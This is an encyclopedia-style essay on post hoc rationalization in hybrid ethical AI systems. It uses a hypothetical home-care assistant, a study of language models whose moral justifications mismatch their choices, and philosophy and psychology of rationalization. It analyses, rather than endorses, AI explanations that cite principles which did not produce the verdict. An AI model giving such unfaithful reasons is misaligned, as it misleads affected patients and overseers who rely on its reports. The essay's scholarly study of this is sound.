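# Post hoc rationalization as an objection to AI explanations that cite moral rules

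## Hybrid ethical systems and the charge against the principles they cite

A hybrid ethical system is an AI system that uses both written moral principles and components trained on data to reach or explain moral decisions. Researchers have proposed or built such systems for reminding patients to take medicine, allocating donor kidneys and supervising a therapy chatbot. Many of these systems also give a moral principle, such as preventing harm or keeping a confidence, as the reason for each decision. One objection is that the trained part of the system has often already settled the decision, and the principle is added afterwards because it fits. This is usually called post hoc rationalization, which roughly means presenting a principle as the reason for a decision it did not help produce.

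### Why designers combine rules with training

Hybrid ethical systems come from machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sorted the field's methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and researchers still use these labels.

In a top-down system, programmers write moral principles in a formal language and the machine applies them to the facts of a case. Anyone who can read the rules can follow the decision. But the designers must foresee by hand all the ways in which circumstances might matter, as Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit note in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024). A bottom-up system avoids this by learning from examples. Delphi, for example, is a neural network trained on 1.7 million moral judgments collected from the public. It predicted moral judgments accurately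 but had systematic biases, according to Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026). People also cannot simply inspect a trained network to see which moral considerations it has learned.

A hybrid ethical system has a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and a rule layer, which holds the written principles. The learned component may only estimate a quantity, such as the chance that a patient will come to harm, or it may choose what to do. The rule layer can apply the principles, cite them, or both. The verdict is the decision about what is permitted, forbidden or best, and the cited principle is the one named in the explanation.

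A system can apply a moral principle and cite it in the same step. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) proposes a rule layer for text generators in which every rule both triggers an action and produces a plain-language rationale for the user. When information is incomplete, for example, the system defers to human expertise and stresses the need for continued monitoring. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes hybrids in which the machine learns some of the information that an ethical theory needs, such as how good or bad each outcome would be, and then applies the theory to that information to help make the decision. But a hybrid doesn't have to use its principles to make decisions. A developer could also attach a rule layer to a finished decision-making system and use it only to write the explanations.

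Designers mostly wanted the written principles to make their systems intelligible. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes a hybrid built for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The researchers asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to count. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and history of cancer. The researchers used those choices to estimate how much priority each kind of patient should get when the algorithm breaks ties between equally large sets of transplants. Because people had picked the features, other people can understand the basis for the algorithm's output. Freedman and colleagues wanted a machine to show why an act is wrong as well as that it is wrong. They argued that otherwise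 nobody can give a comprehensible justification for a controversial decision or check whether the system is working properly.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson had a similar hope for robots. *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010) describes their humanoid robot, which decided when to remind a patient about a medicine and when to e-mail an overseer about a refusal. It weighed the benefit of the medicine, the harm of missing it and the patient's autonomy, using a principle that a learning algorithm had derived in advance from cases people had judged. Such a robot could cite its principle if asked to justify itself, and the Andersons thought people would need that to feel comfortable around it. Jahn and colleagues add a concern about power, that when one network absorbs both a system's goals and its moral constraints, the people affected have no point at which to challenge a decision or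 get it revised.

All of these hopes assume that the cited principle had something to do with the verdict.

### The same sentence from two machines

Suppose an AI home-care assistant looks after a man who has been refusing his medicine and wants the assistant to keep quiet about it. When his daughter asks how he is getting on, the assistant tells her about the refusals and prints "prevent serious harm" under the message as its reason.

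Version A of the assistant has a written rule to disclose when the estimated chance of serious harm is at least 0.6. A learned component estimates the chance at 0.7. The rule layer compares this estimate with the threshold, and the assistant discloses.

In version B, a learned component selects disclosure because the daughter has asked twice. The rule layer then searches its list of principles for one that supports disclosure. Because the chance of harm is 0.7, "prevent serious harm" is a good match, and the assistant prints it.

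The daughter cannot tell Version A from Version B, and neither can the patient if he reads the log later. The two differ visibly only when the details of the case change. If the estimate drops to 0.3 and everything else stays the same, Version A does not disclose, because 0.3 is below the threshold. Version B still discloses, because the daughter has asked twice, but it now cites honesty because the harm principle no longer fits well. If the estimate is 0.7 but the daughter asks only once, Version A discloses as before. Version B does not, and its rule layer will presumably cite respect for confidentiality as the reason.

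An operative principle is one that made a difference to the verdict, whether or not anyone names it. Version A is a rule-first design, in which a principle produces the verdict or can overturn it before the system issues it. The principle it cites is also operative. Version B is a verdict-first design, in which the learned component decides the verdict and the system then finds a principle for it. That principle made no difference to the verdict, which turned on the daughter's persistence, and few people would defend persistence as a reason for breaking a confidence.

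It matters to the patient which version he has at home. Having read "prevent serious harm", he would reasonably conclude that the assistant will keep his secret if he lowers his risk, but this is true only of version A. Or suppose he shows that the estimate should have been 0.3 all along, because his doctor has since halved the dose. Correcting the figure would change version A's decision, but it would change only the reason that version B prints. An engineer who reads a thousand of version B's logs has little advantage over the patient, because every disclosure comes with a principle that fits it.

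### The objection in four premises

Stated as an argument against hybrid ethical systems in general, the objection runs as follows.

1. The learned component settles the verdict without the principle.
2. The system selects the principle because it fits the verdict.
3. A principle selected for its fit does not identify what produced the verdict.
4. An explanation that does not identify what produced the verdict fails the purposes for which people want explanations.

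If all four premises hold for a system, the principles it cites fail as explanations, however sensible they sound. Version B satisfies premises 1 and 2 by construction, but for a real machine someone has to show that they hold.

Premise 1 is false of any system whose principle affects the verdict, as in version A. It would also be false of version B if the rule layer could block a disclosure that no principle supported. Premise 1 may also fail if developers used the principle to train the learned component, because the component may then follow the principle without looking it up. As described above, one can test whether the principle affects the verdict by changing the principle, or the facts it depends on, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

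Recent evidence gives some reason to take premise 1 seriously. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models released in 2024 and 2025 on six classic moral dilemmas. These models cite principles even though they have no separate rule layer. A grading model placed each answer on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning, which runs from avoiding punishment to universal ethical principles, and 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages. For most models, the justification broadly matched the action chosen (the association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). A few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave top-stage justifications for choices that looked more like stage 3 or 4, the stages of social expectation and rule-following.

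A mismatch of that kind suggests that the stated principle did not steer the choice. How strongly is debatable, because Kohlberg's stages describe the reasons people give, and either choice in a dilemma can be defended at more than one stage. The mismatch is also poor evidence for premise 2, since a principle selected to fit the choice should match it. A good match doesn't show that the other models' principles steered their choices, because versions A and B both print a matching principle.

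Premise 2 would be false if the search for a principle could contradict the verdict. Suppose version B's rule layer worked out independently what the principles required, and the assistant printed "no principle supports this disclosure" whenever the answer differed from the learned component's. The citation would still come after the verdict, but it would carry some information because the search could have failed to support that verdict.

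Premise 3 fails where fit is a good guide to cause. If version B's learned component had learned to respond only to the risk of harm, "prevent serious harm" would describe it correctly, even though the rule layer found the principle by matching. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, use an old example from the philosophy of science to resist the step from matching to explaining. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the angle of the sun and the length of the flagpole's shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. A principle might likewise let people predict a machine's verdicts without having produced them.

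That seems right, but a principle that predicted the verdicts across the whole range of cases would still be very useful to the patient, who mainly wants to know what the assistant will do next. The weakness of version B is that its rule layer fits a principle to one verdict at a time, so it can match harm to one verdict and honesty to the next without either principle predicting the one after that.

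Premise 4, which is about what people want, is the one philosophers are most likely to dispute. It is false if a principle that played no part in the verdict can still give people what they need from an explanation. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues roughly this. It treats giving reasons as a functional practice and would judge an artificial moral agent by the justification people can observe, not by the causes of its behaviour. On that view, the question is whether telling the daughter was defensible when the chance of serious harm was 0.7, and "prevent serious harm" answers it equally well for both versions.

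Arnold and colleagues hold the opposite view about robots that share space with people. They argue that presenting a task as falling under a guideline makes a claim about how the system works, and that people act on that claim. They think explanations matter most when something goes wrong. A robot that fumbles an object needs a different repair from one that dropped it because it wrongly registered an instruction from a user, and only a reasonably faithful explanation can distinguish the two. The home-care case supports their view more strongly for the patient, who wants to predict the assistant's behaviour and contest its decisions, than for a daughter who only wants to know whether the assistant was right to tell her.

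### Langley's case against plausible reasons

Some researchers have deliberately built systems that produce post hoc rationalizations. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to explain the moves of a software agent in Frogger, an arcade game where the player steers a frog past cars and across floating logs. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and built a grammar of typical remarks from the recordings. The network then learned to produce a suitable remark from the move and the game states before and after it, without using any information about how the agent had chosen the move.

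The network's remark matched the right entry in the grammar between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common kind of remark was right at most about 20% of the time. People found these explanations more satisfying than an announcement of the move alone or a readout of numbers, even though all three robots they compared behaved identically. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations need not reflect the true decision process, and they expected users who needed more accuracy to want other tools as well.

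The AI researcher Pat Langley (2019) argues in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* that an account of an agent's action is reasonable only if it gives genuine insight into why the agent acted. He rejects plausible post hoc rationalizations even when nobody can interpret the agent's decision procedure.

Langley wants machines to explain their decisions as people often can. Someone who buys a microwave oven can usually list the models she considered, say why she preferred one, and describe how she would have chosen in other circumstances. Langley grants that such reports are seldom perfect, but he thinks they often give important insight into the decision process. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017), Langley, Meadows and colleagues had made the same demand on the grounds that people will not trust autonomous agents that cannot explain the reasoning behind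 their choices.

To meet this demand, an agent has to generate its reasons while it is deciding, as it compares and evaluates the alternatives. It must store a trace of the options and why one of them won, retrieve the relevant part when someone asks, and explain it in terms the questioner can follow. Any moral principle it cites must likewise have been used in making the decision. In Langley's example, a driver takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and at one point driving on the sidewalk, and later explains that saving a life outranked the traffic laws. This is a good explanation because the danger to the friend actually governed the driving, whereas it would be an excuse if the driver always drove that way.

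Langley concludes that agents should make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate. He thinks many established AI methods do this, but "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice."

This is a fairly weak argument for premise 4 because it rests on the comparison with people. Ehsan and colleagues start from the contrary observation that people sometimes lack conscious access to their reasons and make up a plausible account when pressed. If that happens often, human practice is an unreliable standard for machines. Langley's conclusion would then need other support, and the patient's interest in predicting and contesting the assistant's decisions looks like a better candidate.

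It is also unclear how much the conclusion excludes. It clearly rules out version B. Version A has an explicit rule and threshold, and a stored trace would show 0.7 compared with 0.6, which is the sort of record Langley asks for. But a learned component produced the 0.7. If training had led that component to raise its estimate whenever a relative asks twice, the daughter's persistence would again affect the decision, through the estimate, and even an accurate trace of the rule would not reveal it.

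## How rationalization differs from justification, confabulation and lying

People often give perfectly good reasons for a decision after they have made it, so post hoc rationalization has to involve more than a late reason. A person or system rationalizes a verdict in this sense when three conditions hold:

1. The cited principle did not help produce the verdict.
2. The person or system chose the principle because it fits the verdict.
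3. The person or system presents the principle as the reason for which it made the decision.

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives an example of rationalization. A man selling newspapers gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and thinks she got lucky. As she walks away, she tells herself that a couple of last week's papers were wet, so she has been overpaying and it is only fair to keep the money. If she had seen the seller make the same mistake with someone else, she would have thought it plainly wrong for that person to keep quiet.

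Each condition fails in a different version of the case. In the first, Dana keeps a tally of wet newspapers and would have returned the $20 if the tally had been zero, so her principle of evening the score helped produce her decision. It may be a poor reason, since a few wet papers hardly cost her $19, but she reports it correctly.

Or suppose the principle had no effect on what Dana did, but she didn't pick it to fit her action either, because she says "fair's fair" about everything she does. Her account is still false, but it is an empty formula that people who know her will learn to ignore. A machine that printed the same principle under every message would be giving much the same kind of account.

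Finally, suppose Dana admits to a friend that she just wanted the money, but adds that keeping it might be defensible as compensation for the wet papers. She is offering a justification, because she cites a principle that fits what she did without claiming to have acted on it. Her friend can judge that justification on its merits.

Version B of the care assistant meets all three conditions. It discloses because the daughter has asked twice, finds "prevent serious harm" by matching, and prints it as the reason. Version B is rationalizing even when the chance of harm is 0.7 and preventing harm may be an excellent reason to tell the daughter. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, holds that a person with a sound justification is still rationalizing if the wrong goals guide how he uses it.

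### What explains a decision and what would justify it

"The reason" for an action can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. Normative reasons count in favour of an action. Motivating reasons are the considerations a person takes to favour the action and acts on. Explanatory reasons account for the action, but they need not justify it or have motivated the person.

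One consideration can play more than one of these roles. In an example from Alvarez (2008), a person's need for iron both favours eating more spinach and is the reason for which they eat it. But a consideration can also favour an action without being the reason for which someone does it. In the Encyclopedia's example, a tax on sugary drinks would help to reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but the government does so to benefit members who have invested in a low-sugar drinks company.

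Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. He acts on her supposed infidelity, and his belief in it explains the killing, but nothing justifies it, because she has been faithful.

Version A of the care assistant can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the true chance of harm is 0.3, but the learned component estimates it at 0.7. "Prevent serious harm" then correctly identifies the rule that led to the disclosure, although the actual risk is too low to justify it. In version B, with a true chance of 0.7, the risk may well justify telling the daughter, but the assistant tells her because she asked a second time. The accuracy of an explanation therefore doesn't depend on whether the decision was good.

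The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, thinks there is only one notion of a reason, which people use to answer different questions. This helps describe what goes wrong in rationalization. Someone asks Dana why she kept the money, and she replies with something that could be said in favour of keeping it.

### Davidson's neutral use and the critical use

Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" used "rationalization", with no implied criticism, for any genuine explanation of an action by the agent's own reasons. Such a reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. If a woman wants light in the room and believes that flipping a switch will provide it, her desire and belief together explain what appealed to her about flipping the switch.

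Davidson also held that the want and the belief cause the action. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that people have many reasons for an action but act on only one of them, and that only a causal account can identify which one. The woman may also want to wake her brother, who is asleep in the room. Both wants make sense of flipping the switch. If she flipped it for the light, Davidson would say that the wish for light caused the action and the wish to wake her brother did not.

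Davidson's neutral use of "rationalization" already contains the distinction between having a reason and acting on it, and the critical use depends on that distinction. If a person had a reason but it did not cause her action, she did not act on it, and a critic would say she is rationalizing if she cites it to explain the action. One can use this distinction without accepting Davidson's whole theory, as long as the decision depended on one consideration and would have been the same without the other.

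In *A theory of rationalization*, Schwitzgebel (2015) uses "rationalization" in the critical sense, which he contrasts with Davidson's. On his definition, a person rationalizes a claim when she believes it, tries to justify it explicitly, and comes to accept one or more justifications as the rational grounds of her belief, but the causes of the belief are "very different" from those grounds.

Schwitzgebel chose "very different" because he thought it too strict to require that the grounds play no causal part. A justification that someone finds late may help sustain her belief from then on. And she might give up the belief if she could find nothing even vaguely plausible to say for it, so the availability of an excuse is probably part of why she holds it.

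This is also a fair worry about condition 1. Version B's rule layer might block any disclosure for which it can find no principle, but have such a long list of principles that it almost always finds one. The assistant would then need some principle in order to disclose. But if an engineer deleted "prevent serious harm" from the list, the assistant would still disclose and would print "honesty" or "respect for family ties" instead. The principle it cites made no difference, so condition 1 still holds for it.

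Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that in rationalization, a person favours a conclusion because of some distorting factor, such as self-interest, that is poor evidence for it, and the same factor then biases her search for justifications. Dana's wish to keep the $20 leads her to favour keeping it and also lowers her standards for a good argument. Without such a factor, they think it is often fine to look for reasons after reaching a conclusion. They imagine a study by an ice cream manufacturers' group which finds that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader who assumes the study is flawed and then looks for the flaw is not rationalizing in their sense, because her suspicion is well founded.

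Under the three conditions above, she would be rationalizing if she told colleagues that she had rejected the study because of the flaw, when she had actually rejected it because of the sponsor's name. This wider definition suits the objection to AI explanations better because the patient wants to know what determined the disclosure. If the explanation hides the real cause, he is just as badly informed whether that cause is respectable or not.

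Schwitzgebel and Ellis also propose two tests that can be applied to version B. The first is whether the person would have been about as confident without the justification, either by finding another or by giving up the attempt to justify. If "prevent serious harm" were missing from the list, version B would still disclose and would cite something else. The second is whether the person would have found the justification sufficient if she had not preferred the conclusion. Version B's closest equivalent to a preference is its response to the daughter's persistence. If the daughter asks only once, version B does not disclose, even though the chance of harm is still 0.7. Both results point to rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer the tests as signs of rationalization rather than as a definition, because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds reasons that would have convinced her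 anyway.

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz thinks that rationalizers are pretending. In *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense* (2014), he gives the example of Fred, whose paper a prestigious journal has rejected with detailed criticisms. Fred tells himself that his work is too unorthodox, that the referees are lazy, or that they plan to steal his ideas. He settled on his conclusion before weighing any evidence, but he is aiming at a plausible story, so he could not tell himself that the journal rejected the paper because of its font.

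D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, also says that rationalizers know their reasons are not enough to establish their conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Ellis require the person to accept the justification, at least weakly and for a while, and they think someone can rationalize while believing himself entirely objective. D'Cruz cites as evidence that people feel contempt for someone like Fred, and that Fred would probably avoid honest friends who could debunk his story. But a man who sincerely believed his excuses might avoid those friends too, because hearing that one's paper is bad is unpleasant. It therefore seems too strong to require that every rationalizer know his reasons are inadequate. Version B does still fit D'Cruz's description of the search, in which the conclusion is fixed and the reasons only have to look right.

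### Confabulation, lies and short answers

A person confabulates when she sincerely gives a false or ungrounded account of her own reasons. The account need not mention a principle or make her look good. A man who misremembers why he moved a meeting may be confabulating, but he isn't defending anything. Confabulation overlaps with rationalization when the invented account cites a principle that fits the decision. Dana is doing both if she believes that the wet newspapers were her reason.

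Lying depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose a human carer tells the daughter about the refusals in order to end a tiresome phone call, and then writes "to prevent harm" in the log, knowing this is untrue. She is lying, and she also meets the three conditions for post hoc rationalization. Those conditions don't specify what the speaker believes, so they cover both the carer who lies and the carer who has fooled herself. Schwitzgebel and Ellis would not call the lie rationalization, because they exclude justifications that involve a deliberate lie.

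D'Cruz compares the rationalizer to someone producing what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks grandly about the Founding Fathers. He is trying to look patriotic, not to give anyone false beliefs about history, and he misrepresents what he is up to. Unlike the orator, version B presumably doesn't want anything. But its printed reasons resemble his speech in that nothing in the process that produces them depends on whether they are true of the decision.

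A short answer also differs from a rationalization. When version A prints "prevent serious harm", it leaves out the estimate of 0.7, the inputs to that estimate and the threshold of 0.6, but it correctly names the rule that produced the disclosure. Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, treats comprehensibility and fidelity as separate criteria for a good machine explanation, and a brief answer can do reasonably well on both. Small errors needn't matter much either. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a person believes something because she remembers Isaura saying it, when Isaura's husband actually said it. She isn't rationalizing, because she was convinced by the fact that someone trustworthy had said it.

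But a short answer can leave out too much. If version A's threshold dropped from 0.6 to 0.2 whenever a relative asked, the answer "prevent serious harm" would omit that drop, which is what the patient most needed to know.

Several of these terms apply only to something with a mind. Lying requires beliefs and an intention to deceive, and confabulation requires sincerity. Davidson's rationalizations require wants and beliefs, and a motivating reason requires someone who takes a consideration to favour an action. Some AI systems may have states enough like beliefs and wants for these terms to apply, but the objection to hybrid ethical systems does not depend on whether they do.

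An ordinary program can meet all three conditions for post hoc rationalization. Whether a principle changed the output is a question about causes. An engineer may find a search procedure in the code that chooses a principle because it fits, and the program presents that principle as its reason by printing it under the label "reason". Calling version B's output a rationalization therefore doesn't imply that the assistant is hiding something or deceiving itself. The people who sell the assistant do have beliefs, though, and a company that knows how version B works is deceiving patients if it tells them that the log records the assistant's reasons.

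### Why lateness is not the fault

The words "post hoc" suggest that the problem is timing, and some definitions reinforce that impression. Cushman (2020) says in *Rationalization is rational* that a person rationalizes by acting first and then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. For example, a man who eats the last cookie may say afterwards that he did it so that nobody else would feel awkward about taking it.

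*Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), a reply to Cushman, denies that this is the paradigm case. D'Cruz, in another reply, points out that people also rationalize in advance, to get past their caution or their conscience. The man might tell himself the story about awkwardness after he has decided to take the cookie but before he takes it. The story may even help him go ahead, but if another excuse would have worked just as well, it made no difference that he used this one.

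An explanation given after the event can also be accurate. Langley's driver explains why he ran the red lights once the drive is over, and the danger to his friend did govern how he drove. A principle that people recite before they act, meanwhile, may not affect their decision. For example, a hiring committee might open every meeting by reading aloud its commitment to appoint on merit, then give the job to the chair's nephew, as it would have done without the reading.

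Both versions of the care assistant print their principle after the verdict, so timing cannot distinguish them. Suppose instead that the principle comes first, and whoever installs the assistant tells the patient on the first day that it will disclose his secrets only to prevent serious harm.

| | The principle made a difference to the verdict | The principle made no difference to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
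| Stated before the verdict | Version A with the installer's announcement: a policy that the assistant follows | Version B with the installer's announcement: an idle recital |
| Stated after the verdict | Version A's printed reason: an accurate report | Version B's printed reason: a post hoc rationalization |

The patient can rely on the principle only in the two cells of the left-hand column. The announcement for version B misleads him as much as a post hoc rationalization would, but it isn't one, because nobody chose it to fit a verdict.

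Stating a principle early does help in one way, because the patient can check later verdicts against it. If version B tells his daughter when his risk is low, he can see that the assistant has broken the announced policy. He can't check verdicts against the printed reasons, because those change to fit each verdict.

### Three hard cases

A commenter on Schwitzgebel's definition raised the case of a mathematician who believes a claim in a difficult area, then looks for an argument that other mathematicians will accept and finds quite a good one. The grounds she now gives are very different from what first made her believe the claim, so the definition seems to class her as rationalizing, which is clearly wrong. Schwitzgebel replied that once she accepts the argument as compelling, it becomes a new cause of her belief, which may then rest on both the original hunch and the argument.

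If the argument is a full proof, the three conditions show more directly that she isn't rationalizing, because she presents the proof as the reason the theorem is true, not as what led her to guess it. If she told an interviewer that she reached the theorem by working through the proof, she would be misreporting how she found it. It also matters that her search for a proof could have failed. However much she wanted the theorem to be true, each step had to be valid, and she might have found a counterexample instead.

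Moral principles seldom provide such a strict check. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that moral questions typically have no straightforward proof or refutation, which gives people's preferences many chances to affect the outcome. Schwitzgebel's defence doesn't apply to Version B either. After it has printed "prevent serious harm", nothing it does depends on that principle. If someone showed that the principle did not apply, the assistant would not retract the disclosure or behave differently next time.

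In the second case, either of two rules would have been enough to produce the disclosure. Suppose version A also has a rule to disclose to anyone with legal authority over the patient's care, and the daughter has that authority. The chance of harm is 0.7, so both the harm rule and the authority rule call for disclosure. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If an engineer removes either rule and keeps the other, the assistant still discloses. A test that removes one rule at a time would therefore wrongly indicate that neither rule made a difference.

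The engineer can correct the test by switching off the authority rule before testing the harm rule. The assistant then discloses at 0.7 but not at 0.3, so the harm rule does affect its behavior. In version B, the same kind of correction reveals no effect of the harm rule. Once she switches off the assistant's response to the daughter's persistence, it does not disclose at any estimate.

Even the corrected test can credit a rule that did not affect the decision. If the program checks its rules in order and stops at the first one that applies, the authority rule may have decided the case before the harm rule ran. The harm rule would have been enough by itself, and only a record of the actual run would show that it was never used.

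If both rules did run and the assistant prints only "prevent serious harm", its explanation is incomplete but not a rationalization. The patient may lower his risk and then find that his daughter still hears everything. The omission is worse when the other cause is disreputable. Suppose the government taxed sugary drinks both to reduce child obesity and because its members owned shares in the low-sugar company, and either reason would have been enough. Its members can truthfully cite child obesity, but voters would still want to know about the shares.

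The last case is a principle that only raises confidence in a verdict already reached. Suppose a version of the assistant gives disclosure a score and discloses whenever the score is above 0.5. The score starts at 0.2. The daughter's second request adds 0.4, which is enough for disclosure, and the harm principle then adds another 0.2, raising the score to 0.8. Without the harm principle the score would have been 0.6, and the assistant would still have disclosed. Without the second request it would have been 0.4, and the assistant would not have. Citing harm as the reason for the disclosure would therefore be wrong, though harm does explain why the score was as high as 0.8. That could matter a good deal. If the assistant had to consult a nurse whenever the score was below 0.7, for example, the harm principle would be the reason it didn't consult her.

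Schwitzgebel and Ellis discuss the reverse case, in which Miguel has a reason that supports slight confidence, but a bias makes him moderately confident. They find no sharp line between him and Dana. If a score is the sum of its parts, an engineer could report how much each part contributed, but the influences inside a trained network are rarely that easy to separate.

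## Moral dumbfounding and the dispute over what it shows

Langley wants machines to explain their decisions as people often can, but some psychologists doubt that people explain their moral judgments well. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that moral reasoning rarely causes moral judgment and usually comes after it. The best-known evidence for this view is moral dumbfounding, in which someone keeps a moral judgment while admitting she can't give a reason for it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and what it shows.

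### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt was arguing against rationalist theories such as Kohlberg's, in which people reach moral judgments by weighing considerations like harm, rights and fairness. In his social intuitionist model, people reach moral judgments mainly by intuition. He defined a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears in consciousness suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is slower and takes effort, and the reasoner is conscious of at least some of its steps.

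The model has six links. Suppose Ruth hears that a colleague has read someone else's diary and immediately feels that this was wrong (intuitive judgment). When her friend Ben asks why, she searches for arguments that support the judgment she has already made (post hoc reasoning). Hearing those arguments may trigger a new intuition in Ben (reasoned persuasion). Ben may also come to disapprove simply because Ruth does and he likes her (social persuasion). Haidt thought these four links accounted for most moral judgment. He expected the other two, in which Ruth changes her own mind in private, to matter less often. She may reason her way to a conclusion that overrides a weak intuition, or imagine herself in the colleague's position and have a second intuition that conflicts with the first.

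Haidt accepted that reasons can change moral judgments, although he thought a person's reasons mostly change other people's judgments. He meant his model to describe how people make moral judgments, not how they should, and he offered it as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact.

Ruth's search for arguments resembles the search in a verdict-first design. Haidt compares someone in her position to a lawyer building a case, whereas rationalists had pictured a judge looking for the truth.

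### The Julie and Mark interviews

Haidt opens his article with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling together during a college vacation. They decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They both enjoy it, and keeping it secret makes them feel closer.

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia about this story and others. The interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student objected that the couple might have a child with a genetic disorder, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. If she said the act was disgusting, he replied that this did not make it wrong. At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end only 32% did. According to Haidt, many of the others finished by saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain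 it, I just know it's wrong."

The remaining 68% includes everyone who did not approve at the end, even any students who still thought they had a good reason, so it can't be treated as the rate of dumbfounding.

The evidence for dumbfounding was also thin, considering how widely it was cited. Björklund and colleagues published the study as a 29-page report of the psychology department at Lund University, and it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In the doctoral thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) noted that direct evidence for dumbfounding had come from this one study.

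The argument from these interviews to the origin of moral judgments has two premises:

1. If a reason had produced the judgment, a person who gave up the reason would also give up the judgment.
2. The dumbfounded students gave up all their reasons and kept the judgment.

It follows that no reason produced the judgment. An engineer reasons in much the same way after deleting "prevent serious harm" from version B's list and finding that the assistant still discloses. But an interviewer can only argue against a student's belief and listen to her reply, not delete the belief from her mind. Premise 2 therefore holds only if she really accepts that nobody came to harm and has told him every reason she had.

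Premise 1 is doubtful as well. In a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, people read cases suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. The researchers then told them that this evidence, which had shaped their judgments, was worthless, but most of its effect remained. A student's disapproval of Julie and Mark might likewise have come from a belief about harm and persisted after she gave up that belief. Her continued disapproval at the end of the interview is therefore weak evidence about how she came to disapprove.

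### The rationalist reply

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) challenged premise 2. They suspected that most people never believed the story's assurances that the act was harmless.

Twenty-four undergraduates first rated how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 83 to the claim that Julie and Mark would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or people close to them.

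In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 undergraduates in roughly the way the original researchers had, and 21 disapproved of the act. These 21 could choose from a list of five reasons about harm and add their own. The interviewer then told them that, according to the story, no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked for their reasons again. The average number of listed reasons fell from about two to 0.3, but nobody who heard the counterargument changed their mind about the act. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

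These students looked dumbfounded, but at the end of the interview all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Royzman and colleagues pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought the interviewer wanted them to assume that no harm occurred. Ten students had also objected that the act broke a moral rule. Seven of these still said they had no strong reason, although the absence of harm does not answer that objection.

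This is good evidence that the interview could make people stop giving reasons they still held. It is weaker evidence about the 2000 study. Royzman and colleagues, unlike the original interviewer, supplied a list of reasons, and a student may tick a reason she would never have thought of.

The third study tried to find people who truly had no reason for condemning the act. Over a semester, 53 undergraduates completed three surveys. In one they judged the act, and four weeks later they answered questions about two possible reasons for condemning it. The harm principle applied to anyone who did not believe the act was harmless. The norm principle applied to anyone who thought breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody suffers. Only 14 of the 53 accepted neither principle, and only four of those 14 had said the act was not OK.

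Royzman and colleagues interviewed these four and pointed out the inconsistency. One changed her judgment, and another gave up her view that harmless violations are acceptable. A third explained that he had been reporting the usual norm and did not personally disapprove. That left one dumbfounded person in 53, which the researchers describe as not significantly different from none.

The figure of one in 53 makes dumbfounding look rarer than the study can show, because 39 of those people could not have counted as dumbfounded. Of the 14 who could have, four disapproved before the interviews. The interviews also put pressure on people to be consistent, which is awkward for researchers who blame the earlier results on pressure from an interviewer.

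A different comparison supports the rationalists better. About 32 of the 39 students who had a ground for condemning the act did so, compared with four of the 14 who had none. One would expect this difference if people judged the act by its harmfulness or by the norm it broke.

But one would also expect this if people disapproved first and then came to believe in the harm. Haidt had made this point about earlier research on abortion. People who thought abortion wrong tended to believe that life begins at conception, and researchers had concluded that the belief led to the judgment. Haidt replied that the judgment might just as easily have led to the belief.

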